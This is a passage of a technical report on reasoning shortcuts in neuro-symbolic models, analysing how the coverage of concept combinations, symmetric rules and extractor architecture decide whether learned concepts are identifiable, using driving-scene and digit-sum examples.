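# Coverage of concept combinations in training data and the identifiability of symbol grounding

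## What does it mean for a model to ground its concepts correctly?

Neuro-symbolic AI combines two older approaches, neural networks and symbolic programs. Neural networks learn from examples and handle raw data such as images well, but people find it hard to see why a network gave a particular answer. Symbolic programs apply explicit rules to symbols in steps a person can follow, but somebody has to supply the symbols. A neuro-symbolic model uses a neural network to turn raw input into symbols, then applies logical rules to them. This combination appeals most where decisions must comply with known constraints, such as traffic law for a car, and where someone may later want to know the reasons for them.

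The rules refer to symbols by name, but a name doesn't guarantee a meaning. A programmer can write a rule about "pedestrian", but the network determines whether that symbol is active when there is a pedestrian in the picture. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, compared a purely symbolic system to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more characters. Harnad proposed a hybrid system in which learned detectors connect the names of categories to sensory input, and neuro-symbolic models have roughly that structure. Harnad was writing about minds, but researchers who work on these models use "grounding" more narrowly, to mean the correspondence a trained model has learned between its concept symbols and what is in the input. Anyone with annotated images can check this correspondence.

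### From image to label

The models here are neuro-symbolic predictors, which predict a label under fixed rules. In their July 2026 overview, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues divide such a predictor into a concept extractor and an inference layer.

The concept extractor is the neural network. It takes an image x and predicts concepts, which are discrete, nameable properties of the input that the rules refer to, such as "pedestrian present". Its output is a probability for every concept combination c, that is, for every joint assignment of values to all the concepts. The usual notation for this distribution is p(c | x). The inference layer, written β, then derives the label y from the concepts according to the prior knowledge K, the logical rules that the designers wrote down in advance. Training changes the extractor and leaves the rules alone.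 In the probabilistic family of predictors, the whole computation is one sum:

p(y | x; K) = Σ_c p(y | c; K) · p(c | x)

When every concept combination has a single correct label, the factor p(y | c; K) is 1 if the rules assign label y to combination c, and 0 otherwise. So the probability of a label is the total probability of the concept combinations to which the rules assign it.

Suppose a car must stop if and only if a pedestrian or a red light is present, and the extractor assigns probability 0.9 to a red light and, independently, 0.2 to a pedestrian. Then "red light only" has probability 0.72, "both" has 0.18, "pedestrian only" has 0.02 and "neither" has 0.08. The car must stop in the first three cases, so "stop" has probability 0.92.

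Training adjusts the network's parameters to raise the average log probability of the correct label over the training set. Swapping the two probabilities, so that the red light gets 0.2 and the pedestrian 0.9, leaves the probability of "stop" at 0.92 and the loss unchanged. If the picture shows a red light and an empty street, the original extractor is right and the swapped one is badly wrong, but the training signal for that picture doesn't distinguish them.

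Other designs handle uncertainty differently, such as Logic Tensor Networks, which replace true and false with degrees of truth. But Marconato and colleagues point out that when the extractor puts all its probability on one concept combination, all the designs they survey give a label that agrees with ordinary logic. So if the extractor is certain of a wrong combination that yields the right label in one design, that combination yields the right label in the others too.

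### Why the concepts have no labels of their own

The obvious remedy would be to train the network with labels for the concepts in each image, but these labels usually don't exist. BDD-OIA, a dataset of real dashcam images, describes each scene with 21 concepts, so an annotator has to make 21 judgements per image in addition to labelling the driving action.

Not needing those judgements was also part of the original attraction. In *DeepProbLog*, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018) trained a digit recogniser using only pairs of images labelled with the sum of their digits. They never trained the single-digit classifier separately, yet they expected to reuse it for any task that involves digits. That expectation is reasonable only if the classifier has learned the digits themselves, rather than just any labelling that gives the correct sums.

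A cheaper way to get annotations is to ask a vision-language model, a network trained on images together with text, what a picture shows. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) reports that such models were not yet an accurate substitute for expert annotators. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, but in *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) still describe concept annotations as seldom available. They got more accurate concepts by adding human annotations for as little as 1% of the data than by relying on the vision-language model alone. Both papers study a related kind of model, which learns how to predict the label from the concepts, but the annotation problem is the same.

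### Two running examples

The driving task above is a simplified version of BDD-OIA. It has two yes-or-no concepts, red light and pedestrian, so there are four concept combinations. The label is "stop" for three of them and "go" for one.

The digit task comes from DeepProbLog. The input is a pair of images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The concepts are the two digits, the label is their sum, and the prior knowledge is the rule of addition. There are 100 concept combinations and 19 possible sums. Some sums narrow down the digits much more than others. A sum of 0 can only come from 0 + 0, but ten different ordered pairs add up to 9. One can hope that many overlapping sums together leave only one possible value for each digit.

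With too few training examples, a model can predict every label correctly and still misread the concepts. Marconato and colleagues describe a training set of just two pairs of digit images labeled with their sums, a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and a 2 and a 3 with the label 5. A network that reads each image separately can fit both examples by reading all four digits correctly. It can also fit them with every digit wrong, by reading the 4 as a 3, the 5 as a 6, the 2 as a 4 and the 3 as a 1, since these readings give the same sums.

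### Concept maps and reasoning shortcuts

A model grounds its concepts correctly when its concept map α is the identity, so that every true concept combination goes to itself. The concept map is the function from true to predicted combinations that the model's extractor induces. For a true combination g, α(g) is the extractor's output averaged over all inputs whose true combination is g. If the extractor always gives the same confident answer c for g, then α sends g to c. Otherwise, α(g) is a probability distribution over combinations.

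Here are three concept maps for the driving task. Each entry gives the red light first and the pedestrian second.

| True combination | Correct label | Intended map | Merging map | Swapping map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no, no | go | no, no | no, no | no, no |
| no, yes | stop | no, yes | yes, no | yes, no |
| yes, no | stop | yes, no | yes, no | no, yes |
| yes, yes | stop | yes, yes | yes, no | yes, yes |

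The merging map outputs "red light" whenever there is a red light or a pedestrian, and never outputs "pedestrian". The swapping map exchanges the two concepts. Applying the stopping rule to the output of any of the three maps gives go, stop, stop, stop, which is correct in every case.

The merging and swapping maps are reasoning shortcuts, which are unintended groundings that yield the correct label on all the training data. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Teso and colleagues, 2023) formally defines a shortcut as a distribution over concepts that reaches the highest possible likelihood on the training set but differs from the true distribution. More recent work expresses the same idea through the concept map. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) defines a shortcut compactly as a relabelling α of the concepts with β(α(c))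 = β(c), which changes their meaning without changing the label.

In the overview's version, the equation has to hold only for combinations in the support, the set of concept combinations that have non-zero probability in the training distribution. If no training image shows a pedestrian at a red light, the equation need not hold for the last row of the table, and a map could send that combination to "no, no", and hence to "go", without any training error. Coverage is how much of the set of possible combinations the support contains. The term also applies to a finite dataset, which may lack some combinations that the distribution would eventually produce.

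Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the distribution of the observable data and the model's assumptions together determine it uniquely. For concepts, this means that every model with the best possible fit has the same grounding. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats this as a constraint problem, in which the constraints may admit exactly one mapping or several. In the driving task, they admit several when the extractor is free to learn any map. The table already contains all four combinations, so neither better coverage nor unlimited further images would reduce them to one.

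The digit task has an advantage because its labels carry more information, but a small change to the label can remove this advantage. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato et al., 2025) considers a version in which the label records only whether the sum is odd or even. A network can then classify every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1 and still label every pair correctly.

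Label accuracy cannot reveal a shortcut, because the shortcut and the intended map both give the correct labels on the support of the training distribution. A held-out test set drawn from the same distribution doesn't help, since the two maps also agree there. Telling them apart requires some concept annotations, or a situation in which the two groundings lead to different labels.

The gap between a model's performance on labels and on concepts can be very large. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, trained DeepProbLog on a version of the digit task with a restricted set of digit pairs. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and runs from 0 to 1, was 0.94 on the labels and 0.06 on the concepts.

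### What the theory takes for granted

Most of the theory assumes that a good enough network could determine the true concepts from the input without ambiguity, and that each concept combination has exactly one correct label. Researchers also assume that the rules are correct and that the concepts contain everything about the image that matters for the label.

Recoverability ensures that correct grounding is possible, meaning that the identity is among the maps a sufficiently flexible network could learn. The one-label assumption makes a map simple to check, because for each combination in the support the map either gives the right label or doesn't. Marconato and colleagues showed in 2023 that if a combination can have several labels, some best-fitting models may not be mixtures of deterministic maps, which give each combination a single answer. A list of the deterministic maps then no longer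 describes everything that can go wrong.

The 2026 overview treats both assumptions as satisfied in the digit task and in BDD-OIA. This seems fair for the digits, apart from the occasional one that could be a 4 or a 9. For street scenes, it is defensible if "pedestrian present" means that a pedestrian is visible in the frame, but false if the concept includes pedestrians hidden behind a parked van. The shortcuts in the table occur even under these favourable conditions, with clean inputs and correct rules, so noise is not their cause.

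### The ambulance

As Marconato and colleagues note in their overview, a shortcut does no harm if the model only needs to predict the right label under the same rules and on the same kind of data as in training. It becomes a problem when someone relies on the concepts themselves.

Their standard illustration, from the 2023 paper, is an autonomous ambulance. Engineers take the concept extractor from the ordinary car and pair it with a new rule that lets the vehicle pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road. Suppose the extractor has learned the merging map, and a pedestrian steps out on a street with no red light. The extractor outputs a red light and no pedestrian. Under the old rule, the car correctly stops. Under the new rule, in an emergency, the ambulance drives on. The new rule is sensible, and the fault lies in the extractor, which makes the same error in both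 cases. The error had no effect under the old rule because a red light and a pedestrian both require the car to stop.

Bortolotti and colleagues tested this scenario in 2024 on computer-generated traffic scenes, keeping the concepts and changing the rules. The label score of DeepProbLog fell from 0.80 to 0.62, and that of Logic Tensor Networks fell from 0.82 to 0.72. Both models receive the new rules, so poor concepts are the likely explanation for the drop, and their concept scores were already below 0.5 before the change. The experiment is an imperfect example of a shortcut, because a shortcut in the strict sense makes no labelling errors on its training data, and both models made some under the original rules.

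Incorrect grounding also makes a model's explanations wrong. When the model with the merging map stops for a pedestrian, its explanation would refer to a red light that isn't there. Formal verification is also affected. An engineer might prove that the vehicle always stops when the concept "pedestrian" is active, but that proof doesn't protect pedestrians if the concept never becomes active when someone is in the road.

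Marconato and colleagues showed in 2023 that four factors determine which shortcuts exist for a given task: the prior knowledge, the support of the training distribution, the loss function and the architecture of the concept extractor. This report focuses on the support of the training distribution.

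## How does a missing combination let a wrong grounding fit every example?

A concept map α fits the training data when it preserves the label of every combination in the support:

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the support

Each combination in the support contributes one equation, and a map has to satisfy them all. Removing a combination from the data deletes its equation. Every map that satisfied the original equations still satisfies the remaining ones, and some maps that failed only because of the deleted equation may now satisfy them too.

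In 2023, Marconato and colleagues turned this condition into a count of the deterministic maps that the extractor can represent and that satisfy all the equations. The intended map always satisfies them, so the count is at least one, and every other map counted is a shortcut. Bortolotti and colleagues proved that, under some further assumptions, the grounding is identifiable when the intended map is the only one. If a second map also satisfies the equations, a probabilistic predictor usually has infinitely many best fits, because any mixture of the two maps that the extractor can represent also fits.

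How often a combination occurs does not affect the count. A combination that occurs in one image in a million contributes the same equation as one that occurs in every second image. For realistic tasks, the number of maps is so large that researchers use software to count them. For small tasks, the maps can be counted by hand, which shows which equations rule out maps.

### Sixteen maps for two detectors

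In the driving task, two digits represent each combination, the first for the pedestrian and the second for the red light. So 00 is neither, 01 is a red light alone, 10 is a pedestrian alone, and 11 is both.

Suppose the extractor is factorised, so that its pedestrian output depends only on whether there is a pedestrian, and its red-light output only on whether there is a red light. Each output can be correct, inverted, always on or always off, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 possible maps.

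The empty street is labeled "go", so both detectors must be off when their object is absent. This cuts the 16 maps to four, in which each detector is either correct or permanently off. The lone red light is labeled "stop" and the pedestrian detector is off, so the red-light detector must be on. The lone pedestrian settles the pedestrian detector in the same way, leaving only the intended map.

This result does not depend on the combination 11. Its equation requires at least one detector to be on when both objects are present, and two correct detectors already satisfy that. Data that contain only 00, 01 and 10 therefore leave one map, just as full support does, so grounding these two concepts does not require images of pedestrians at red lights. Marconato and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the number of maps increases when the support is incomplete, but with a factorised extractor it can also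 stay the same.

Now suppose that the missing combination is 10, so that pedestrians appear only at red lights. This isn't far-fetched, since people often cross when the cars have a red light. The data contain 00, 01 and 11. The lone red light still settles the red-light detector. But the only images with a pedestrian also show a red light, which is sufficient for "stop" by itself. Two maps fit:

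- Both detectors are correct.
- The red-light detector is correct and the pedestrian detector is permanently off.

A car with the second map labels every training image correctly, but when there is a pedestrian and no red light, it outputs 00 and drives on.

If the data contain only 00 and 11, three maps fit. Both detectors may be correct, or only the pedestrian detector works and the other is always off, or only the red-light detector works and the other is always off. At least one must work, because otherwise 11 would produce "go". One is enough, because the pedestrian and the red light are always either both present or both absent.

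The worst single combination to leave out is the empty street. The data then contain only 01, 10 and 11, every label is "stop", and eight maps fit. One is the intended map. In each of the other seven, at least one detector is always on, so the output is "stop" whatever the other detector does, and the car would never move.

Three datasets can each cover three of the four combinations and leave one, two or eight maps, so the percentage of combinations covered is a poor guide to grounding in this task. A more useful test is whether each concept decides the label on its own somewhere in the data. The images of 00 and 10 differ only in the pedestrian and have different labels, so the pedestrian decides the label there. The images of 01 and 11 also differ only in the pedestrian, but the car stops in both, so comparing them gives no information about the pedestrian detector.

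### When the extractor can treat every combination separately

A factorised extractor is a strong assumption. A large network that processes the whole image could respond to a pedestrian at a red light in a way unrelated to its response to either object alone. If the network can represent any map, it can send each of the four true combinations to any of the four outputs, which gives 4⁴ = 256 possible maps.

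Each equation now constrains only the output for its own combination, so the total is a product with one factor for each combination. A seen combination contributes the number of concept vectors that share its label, because the extractor can output any of them without error. An unseen combination contributes |C|, the number of all concept vectors, because no equation constrains its output. Marconato, Teso and Passerini, in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, derived the product for data that contain every combination.

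In the driving task, one concept vector leads to "go" and three lead to "stop". With full support, the count is 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Without 11 it is 1 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 36, and with only 00 and 11 it is 1 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 48.

| Combinations in the data | Maps that fit, factorised extractor (of 16) | Maps that fit, unrestricted extractor (of 256) |
|---|---|---|
| 00, 01, 10, 11 | 1 | 27 |
| 00, 01, 10 | 1 | 36 |
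| 00, 01, 11 | 2 | 36 |
| 00, 11 | 3 | 48 |
| 01, 10, 11 | 8 | 108 |

The last column counts errors on combinations seen in training together with errors on combinations that never occur there, so it doesn't by itself show that coverage helps an unrestricted extractor, even to a lesser degree. Marconato and colleagues, in their 2026 overview, call a map a shortcut if it differs from the identity on any combination, including those that never occur in training. Of the 36 maps that fit when 11 is missing, four read all three seen combinations correctly, and three of those four misread only 11.

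If we count only the different ways to read the seen combinations, there are 27 with full support, 9 without 11, and 3 with just 00 and 11. The count falls with coverage because there are fewer combinations to misread, but each seen combination still has the same possible readings. For example, a lone red light can be read as a red light, a pedestrian or both, whether the data contain all four combinations or only lone red lights and empty streets.

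Coverage can therefore fix the meaning of a seen combination only if the extractor shares structure across combinations, so that its behaviour on one limits its behaviour on another. In the factorised case, for example, the equation for the empty street ruled out detectors that would have given wrong outputs on other combinations.

In the digit task, suppose the training data contain all 100 pairs of digits with their sums. For a network that reads both images together, Marconato and colleagues give the number of maps that fit these data as a product, which is about 5 × 10⁷⁸. One of these maps exchanges the two digits in every pair. If the network reads each image separately, only one map fits the same data.

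The product grows quickly because M concept vectors with the same label contribute a factor of M to the power M. In BDD-OIA, the decision to turn left depends on six concepts, which give 64 concept vectors. Seven allow the turn and 57 don't. Marconato and colleagues count 7⁷ × 57⁵⁷ maps, or about 10¹⁰⁶, for this decision alone, even when every combination is in the data.

Engineers can enforce sharing in the digit task by cutting the input in two and running the same network on both halves. This is harder with a street scene because, as Marconato and colleagues note in the overview, separate processing there needs either bounding boxes, which datasets seldom include, or an object detector, which makes errors of its own. The factorised version of the driving task also assumes much of what one would like to prove, namely that the output named "pedestrian" responds only to pedestrians, even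 if it responds in the wrong way. Real networks probably lie between the two columns of the table. A network that has learned to respond to red lights on empty streets will often respond to them on busy ones too, but the label equations don't guarantee this.

### What full coverage leaves open

No data are missing in the first row, so missing data can't explain its 27 maps. One of them is the swapping map, or swap, which fits because the stopping rule treats the two concepts alike.

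The factorised extractor excluded the swap by assumption, but a slightly weaker assumption allows it. Suppose each output responds to one kind of object and the two outputs respond to different kinds, but the architecture doesn't determine which output responds to which kind. With full support, only the intended map and the swap then fit.

Exclusive-or (XOR) has the same problem even with a shared reader. In the two-bit version, the input is a pair of images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and the label is 1 if the two bits differ. An unrestricted extractor has 16 maps that fit all four combinations. A shared reader has only four possible behaviours, since it can read a 0 as either bit and a 1 as either bit. The pairs 00 and 11 exclude none of them, because every shared reader gives two matching digits the same bit, which produces the correct label of 0. A single example of 01 or 10 excludes the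 two readers that give both digits the same bit. The correct reader and the one that flips every bit remain, even when the training data covers all four combinations.

Adding a third bit removes the flip. The label is now 1 if the number of ones is odd, and Marconato and colleagues show that two of the eight combinations are enough to determine how a shared reader reads each bit. Three zeros have the label 0, so the reader must read a 0 as 0, since three ones would give the label 1. Two zeros and a one have the label 1, so it must also read a 1 as 1. For an unrestricted extractor, 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 maps still fit all eight combinations.

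To tell whether an ambiguity comes from missing data or from symmetric rules, we can check a wrong map that fits the data against the equations for all possible combinations. If the map fails an equation, it fits only because that combination is missing from the data, and adding examples of it will rule the map out. If the map passes them all, more examples of this kind cannot help, and the remedy has to be a different rule, an additional label or a more restricted extractor. For example, when pedestrians appear only at red lights, a pedestrian detector that is always off fits the data, but scenes with a pedestrian and no red light rule it out. The swap passes all four equations, so more scenes cannot rule it out.

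A symmetric rule gives no reason to prefer one reading, but a model can at least represent the uncertainty. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* groups together the concept combinations that label-preserving relabellings turn into one another, and describes these groups as the orbits of a symmetry. If the swap is the only symmetry in the driving task, a lone pedestrian and a lone red light form one group, while the empty street and the joint scene each form their own. The paper's recommended model spreads its probability evenly within each group, so for a lone red light it would give probability 0.5 to "red light only" and 0.5 to "pedestrian only". The concepts remain ungrounded, but anyone who inspects them can see the ambiguity.

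### A pedestrian at a green light

An extra rule can break the symmetry, but only if the wrong grounding violates it on some training image. Marconato and colleagues suggest adding green lights to the driving task, along with a rule that a red light and a green light never occur together. An output that contains both then violates the rules whatever the label is, so a model that produces such an output for a training image cannot fit that image.

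The rule leaves six possible scenes. The table shows the output of the swap for each, assuming the model reads green lights correctly.

| True scene | Correct label | Output of the swap | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | go | nothing | yes |
| green light | go | green light | yes |
| red light | stop | pedestrian | yes |
| pedestrian | stop | red light | yes |
| pedestrian and red light | stop | pedestrian and red light | yes |
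| pedestrian and green light | stop | red light and green light | no |

Only the last scene, with a pedestrian in front of a car that has a green light, rules out the swap. If the data contain every other scene but not this one, the swap still fits every example despite the new rule. The new rule therefore turns a problem of symmetry into one of coverage, and careful pedestrians avoid the combination that the data need to include.

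The rule is also one-sided. The merging map, which reports any pedestrian as a red light, outputs red and green together when there is a pedestrian at a green light, so the same scene excludes it. The opposite map reports a pedestrian whenever there is a red light or a pedestrian. Because it never reports a red light, it can't violate a rule about red lights, and it gives the right label in all six scenes. In the autonomous ambulance, this extractor would report a pedestrian at every red light, and the ambulance would stop even in an emergency. This is much safer than the reverse error, but it defeats the purpose of the emergency rule.

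The assumption about green lights matters too. Under the original stopping rule, a green light doesn't affect the label, so the green-light detector could be permanently off. The swap combined with such a detector fits all six scenes, because it never outputs red and green together. Making "go" depend on a green light, as Marconato and colleagues do in one version of the task, can rule this out. If the green-light output depends only on green lights, a scene with a green light and a free road then forces that output on, and a scene with a green light and a pedestrian excludes the swap, so the data must include both scenes.

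### From sixty readings of four digits to one

In the digit task, a shared reader gives each digit a value from 0 to 9, whichever image the digit is in. If f(4) stands for the value that the reader gives to a 4, and so on, the two training examples from the overview require:

f(4) + f(5) = 9 and f(3) + f(2) = 5

The first has ten solutions, from 0 + 9 to 9 + 0. The second has six, from 0 + 5 to 5 + 0. The two equations have no digit in common, so the reader can combine any solution of one with any solution of the other, and there are 10 × 6 = 60 readings of the four digits. (The six digits that never occur are completely free, but they are left out of the count here.)

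Marconato and colleagues add two examples, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, which leave only one possible reading. The first gives f(5) = 5, and so f(4) = 4. The second then gives f(3) = 3, and so f(2) = 2.

Either example alone would cut the 60 readings to six. The pair of fives fixes the values of the 4 and the 5 but leaves all six solutions for the 3 and the 2. The sum 5 + 3 = 8 fixes no single digit, but it links all four, so that choosing a value for the 5 determines the other three. Six values for the 5 keep all four digits between 0 and 9.

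Additional labels can also reduce the number of readings that fit, without any new combinations. Suppose that each of the two original examples also has a label for whether the first digit is greater than the second. The reader must then give the 4 a value no greater than the 5, which leaves five solutions, and the 3 a greater value than the 2, which leaves three, for a total of 15 readings. If the additional label is the product of the digits instead, four readings remain, because a reader that takes the 4 for a 5 and the 5 for a 4 still gets the sum 9 and the product 20, and the 3 and the 2 can be swapped in the same way. Marconato and colleagues mistakenly state in the overview that the sum and the product together leave only the intended reading for these two examples. Swapping the digits does change the comparison label, so with all three labels only the intended reading fits.

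### Which pairs of digits fix the rest

A graph shows at a glance whether a set of sums determines the digits. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* represents each thing the network must name as a node and joins two nodes when a constraint involves both. For digit sums, the nodes are the ten digits and each training pair is an edge. A pair of equal digits is a loop from a node to itself.

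The reader's error on a digit is the difference between the value it gives and the true one, d(i) = f(i) − i. If the training data contain the pair i and j, the reader must get their sum right, so:

f(i) + f(j) = i + j, and therefore d(j) = −d(i)

If one digit has an error of +2, every digit that appears with it must have an error of −2, every digit that appears with those must have an error of +2, and so on. Within a connected component (a set of digits linked directly or indirectly by edges), all errors have the same size and alternate in sign.

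If the component contains a cycle with an odd number of edges, following the cycle from a digit back to itself changes the error's sign an odd number of times. That digit's error must equal its own negative, which makes it zero, along with every other error in the component. A pair of equal digits counts as a cycle with one edge, so the ten pairs from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9 are enough to fix all ten digits, as Marconato and colleagues point out, even though they are only a tenth of the possible pairs.

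If the component has no odd cycle, its digits fall into two groups, and every edge runs from one group to the other. The reader can add a number to every digit in one group and subtract it from every digit in the other without changing any sum. No other change preserves the sums, and the only limit on this shift is that all values must stay between 0 and 9. Different components shift independently, so the total number of readings is the product of the number for each component. A digit that never appears in training is a component of its own with ten possible values.

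A small example from Marconato and colleagues fits the rule. With the sums 0 + 1 = 1 and 0 + 2 = 2, there are two readings, the intended one and one that reads the digits 0, 1 and 2 as 1, 0 and 1. The shift stops there, because the next step would take the 1 below zero. Further pairs may or may not help:

- Adding 1 + 3 = 4 extends the component but closes no cycle. There are still two readings, and the wrong one takes the 3 for a 4.
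- Adding 2 + 3 = 5 as well closes a cycle of four edges. The wrong reading gives 1 + 4, which is also 5, so it still fits.
- Adding 1 + 2 = 3 instead closes a triangle. The wrong reading gives 0 + 1, which isn't 3, and every digit is now correct.

The number of different pairs is therefore as poor a guide here as it was for driving scenes. The pairs of one even and one odd digit make up 50 of the 100 ordered pairs, and every digit appears with five others. But this graph has no odd cycle, since every edge joins an even digit to an odd one. A reader can add one to every even digit and subtract one from every odd digit, which swaps 0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on. It then gets all ten digits wrong and all 50 sums right. MNIST-EvenOdd, a benchmark whose training pairs never mix even and odd digits, has free shifts for the same reason.

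The range of values can sometimes fix the digits even without an odd cycle. If 0 and 9 are in the same group, any shift pushes 0 below the range or 9 above it. Nine pairs can therefore be enough. For example, pairing the digit 5 with each of the other nine digits gives a graph with no cycles, but it fixes every digit because 0 and 9 are in the same group.

All of this depends on using one reader for both images. If one network reads the left image and another reads the right, a 5 on the left and a 5 on the right are different nodes. Every edge then joins a left node to a right node, so the graph has no odd cycles, whatever the data. The ten pairs of equal digits, which fix a shared reader completely, now form ten separate components, and the two networks can fit them in 893,025 ways. With all 100 ordered pairs, the intended reading is again the only one that fits, but only because digits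 can't go below 0 or above 9.

Some analyses get smaller counts because they assume that the reader never gives two digits the same value. *Constraint-Based Analysis* assumes this for most of its results. One of its examples has the digits 0 to 3 and the sums 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3. The graph rule gives 4 × 4 = 16 readings, and eight of them use four different values. In another example, MNIST-Half, the digits run from 0 to 4 and the sums are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. The sum 0 + 0 fixes 0, and 0 + 1 then fixes 1. The other three digits keep a free shift, which allows three readings. Only the intended reading gives every digit a different value, so the paper finds a unique solution. But training on labels doesn't require the values to be different, so a network could learn either of the other two readings.

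The odd-cycle rule is specific to addition. *Constraint-Based Analysis* gives a three-node example in which each value must be one more than the previous value, counting 0, 1, 2 and then 0 again. The graph is connected, yet three readings fit, because all the values can shift together by one or two steps around the circle. Under a rule about differences, an error passes from node to node with its sign unchanged, so going round a cycle never produces a contradiction. The circle also has no smallest or largest value to block the shift. The paper leaves open which general conditions on the constraints guarantee a single solution.

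Two-bit XOR is more deceptive because it is addition with 1 + 1 = 0. Errors still change sign from one bit to the next, but 1 is its own negative in this arithmetic, so an error that equals its own negative can be either 0 or 1. An error of 1 on both bits is the flip, which no odd cycle excludes.

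## What do identifiability theorems assume about coverage?

Counting maps by hand settles one small task at a time, but several groups have also proved general results. Most of these describe a model that fits the whole data distribution as well as possible, as it could with unlimited training examples. Even unlimited examples may not cover every combination, because a combination with probability zero never occurs. Each result therefore involves the support, the set of combinations with nonzero probability, though not always in the same part of the theorem.

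### Why an unrestricted extractor has several best fits

Marconato and colleagues begin with a condition for the best fit. Let f* be the true concept extractor, which gives the correct concepts for every image, and f the learned one. The model reaches the highest possible likelihood if and only if

β(f(x)) = β(f*(x)) for almost every x in the support of the training inputs

"Almost every" allows exceptions whose total probability is zero. The two extractors must lead to the same labels on images that the training distribution can produce, but they may differ freely on other images.

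If two different concept distributions lead to the same observed label, f* is not identifiable, because a model can have the best fit without recovering it. The proof constructs such a model from two concept distributions, p and p′, that the inference layer turns into the same label distribution. The model f outputs p′ wherever f* outputs p and copies f* everywhere else. Its label predictions match those of f*, so it fits equally well, but its concepts are wrong on the images where f* outputs p. In the driving task, p could put all its probability on a lone pedestrian and p′ on a lone red light. Then f would report every lone pedestrian as a red light and read all other scenes correctly.

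An unrestricted extractor can always make this change, because it can alter its output for one group of images without affecting the others. The training data must include inputs on which f* outputs p, but they need not include any on which it outputs p′. For example, if the data contain lone pedestrians but no lone red lights, f can still label the pedestrians as red lights. Adding images of lone red lights wouldn't exclude this f, because they constrain only its output on those images.

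The construction fails only if the rules allow exactly one concept vector for each label that occurs in training. A dataset of only empty streets meets this condition because every label is "go" and the rules allow "go" for only one concept vector. Every best-fitting model therefore assigns the correct concepts to the empty streets. The grounding is identifiable on the support, although the dataset would be unsuitable for training a car.

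### When the intended map is the only one left

In 2025, Bortolotti and colleagues proved that every model with the best fit has the intended grounding if two conditions hold. The identity must be the only deterministic map that satisfies the equations for the support, and the inference layer must have a property called extremality. As before, the result assumes that the image determines the true concepts and that each combination of concepts has one correct label.

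Extremality is assumed because the count covers only deterministic maps, while a trained network outputs probabilities. It rules out a network that fits perfectly by blending the identity with a map that fails on its own. Suppose two images show a 0 and a 1, and the label is their sum, 1. If the extractor gives probability 0.7 to the digits 0 and 1, and 0.3 to the digits 0 and 2, a probabilistic inference layer gives 0.7 to the label 1 and 0.3 to the label 2. Either reading alone would give its own sum a probability of 1, so dividing the probability between them lowers the top label probability to 0.7.

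Extremality requires this of every two concept vectors c and c′ with different labels, and of every λ strictly between 0 and 1:

max_y β(λc + (1 − λ)c′)_y < max( max_y β(c)_y , max_y β(c′)_y )

Here λc + (1 − λ)c′ is the distribution that gives probability λ to c and the rest to c′.

The 2025 preprint uses "≤" in the definition but "<" in the proof, and the overview by Marconato and colleagues also uses "<". The difference matters for an inference layer that picks the most probable concept vector and applies the rules to that alone. For the 0.7 and 0.3 above, this layer would output the sum 1 with certainty. It satisfies the version with "≤", but the extractor can leave 0.3 on a wrong reading without worsening the fit, so the best fit no longer determines the concept probabilities. DeepProbLog and other probabilistic predictors satisfy the strict version, as do Logic Tensor Networks with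 suitable operators. Bortolotti and colleagues caution that the strict version doesn't hold for concept-based models in general.

With extremality in place, the proof takes a blend of the identity, with weight λ, and some other deterministic map. Since the other map doesn't fit, the support contains a combination that it sends to a concept vector with the wrong label. The network can produce the blend on images of that combination in two ways:

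- It can answer confidently on every image and use the wrong map for a share 1 − λ of them. Those images then get the wrong label.
- It can divide its probability between the two concept vectors on a single image. By extremality, the top label probability is then below 1, whereas a best fit gives the correct label a probability of exactly 1.

So the blend isn't a best fit in either case. The published proof considers blends of two maps, and the definition of extremality likewise covers two concept vectors at a time. For a probabilistic layer, larger blends are no harder to rule out, because the correct label reaches probability 1 only if every concept vector with positive probability has that label. Every map in a perfectly fitting blend must therefore fit by itself, so if the identity is the only map that does, no blend of different maps fits perfectly.

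### What the theorem requires of the data

Bortolotti and colleagues state the theorem for an extractor that can learn any function, and its condition is very hard to meet in that setting. The number of maps for such an extractor is a product with one factor per combination, and it equals 1 only if every factor is 1. A single unseen combination therefore breaks the condition, as does a single label shared by two combinations.

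An unrestricted extractor thus needs full support and a separate label for every concept combination. The driving task would need four labels instead of two, and the digit task 100 instead of 19. Each label would then identify a single combination and be as informative as a full concept annotation, so for unrestricted extractors the theorem applies only to tasks that have no grounding problem.

It is more useful when the architecture restricts the possible maps. Bortolotti and colleagues always process the objects separately in their experiments, and they treat ordinary digit addition as meeting the theorem's conditions. The count in the overview also includes only maps that the chosen class of extractors can induce.

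Blends need a slightly different argument, because a factorised extractor multiplies the probabilities of its separate outputs. Suppose the data contain 00, 01 and 10, with the pedestrian first and the red light second, and the pedestrian detector gives real pedestrians a probability of only 0.9. A lone pedestrian then gets the label "stop" with probability 0.9, which isn't a best fit. In general, choosing any output with positive probability for each true concept value gives a deterministic factorised map. If the original extractor fits perfectly, so does this map, because the extractor gave positive probability to every combination the map outputs for scenes in the support. So when only the identity map fits, no detector in a perfectly fitting extractor can give positive probability to a wrong value.

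### Which images the conclusion covers

Under the theorem's condition, f(x) = f*(x) for almost every image the training distribution can produce. But that condition is about maps on all combinations, including those that never occur.

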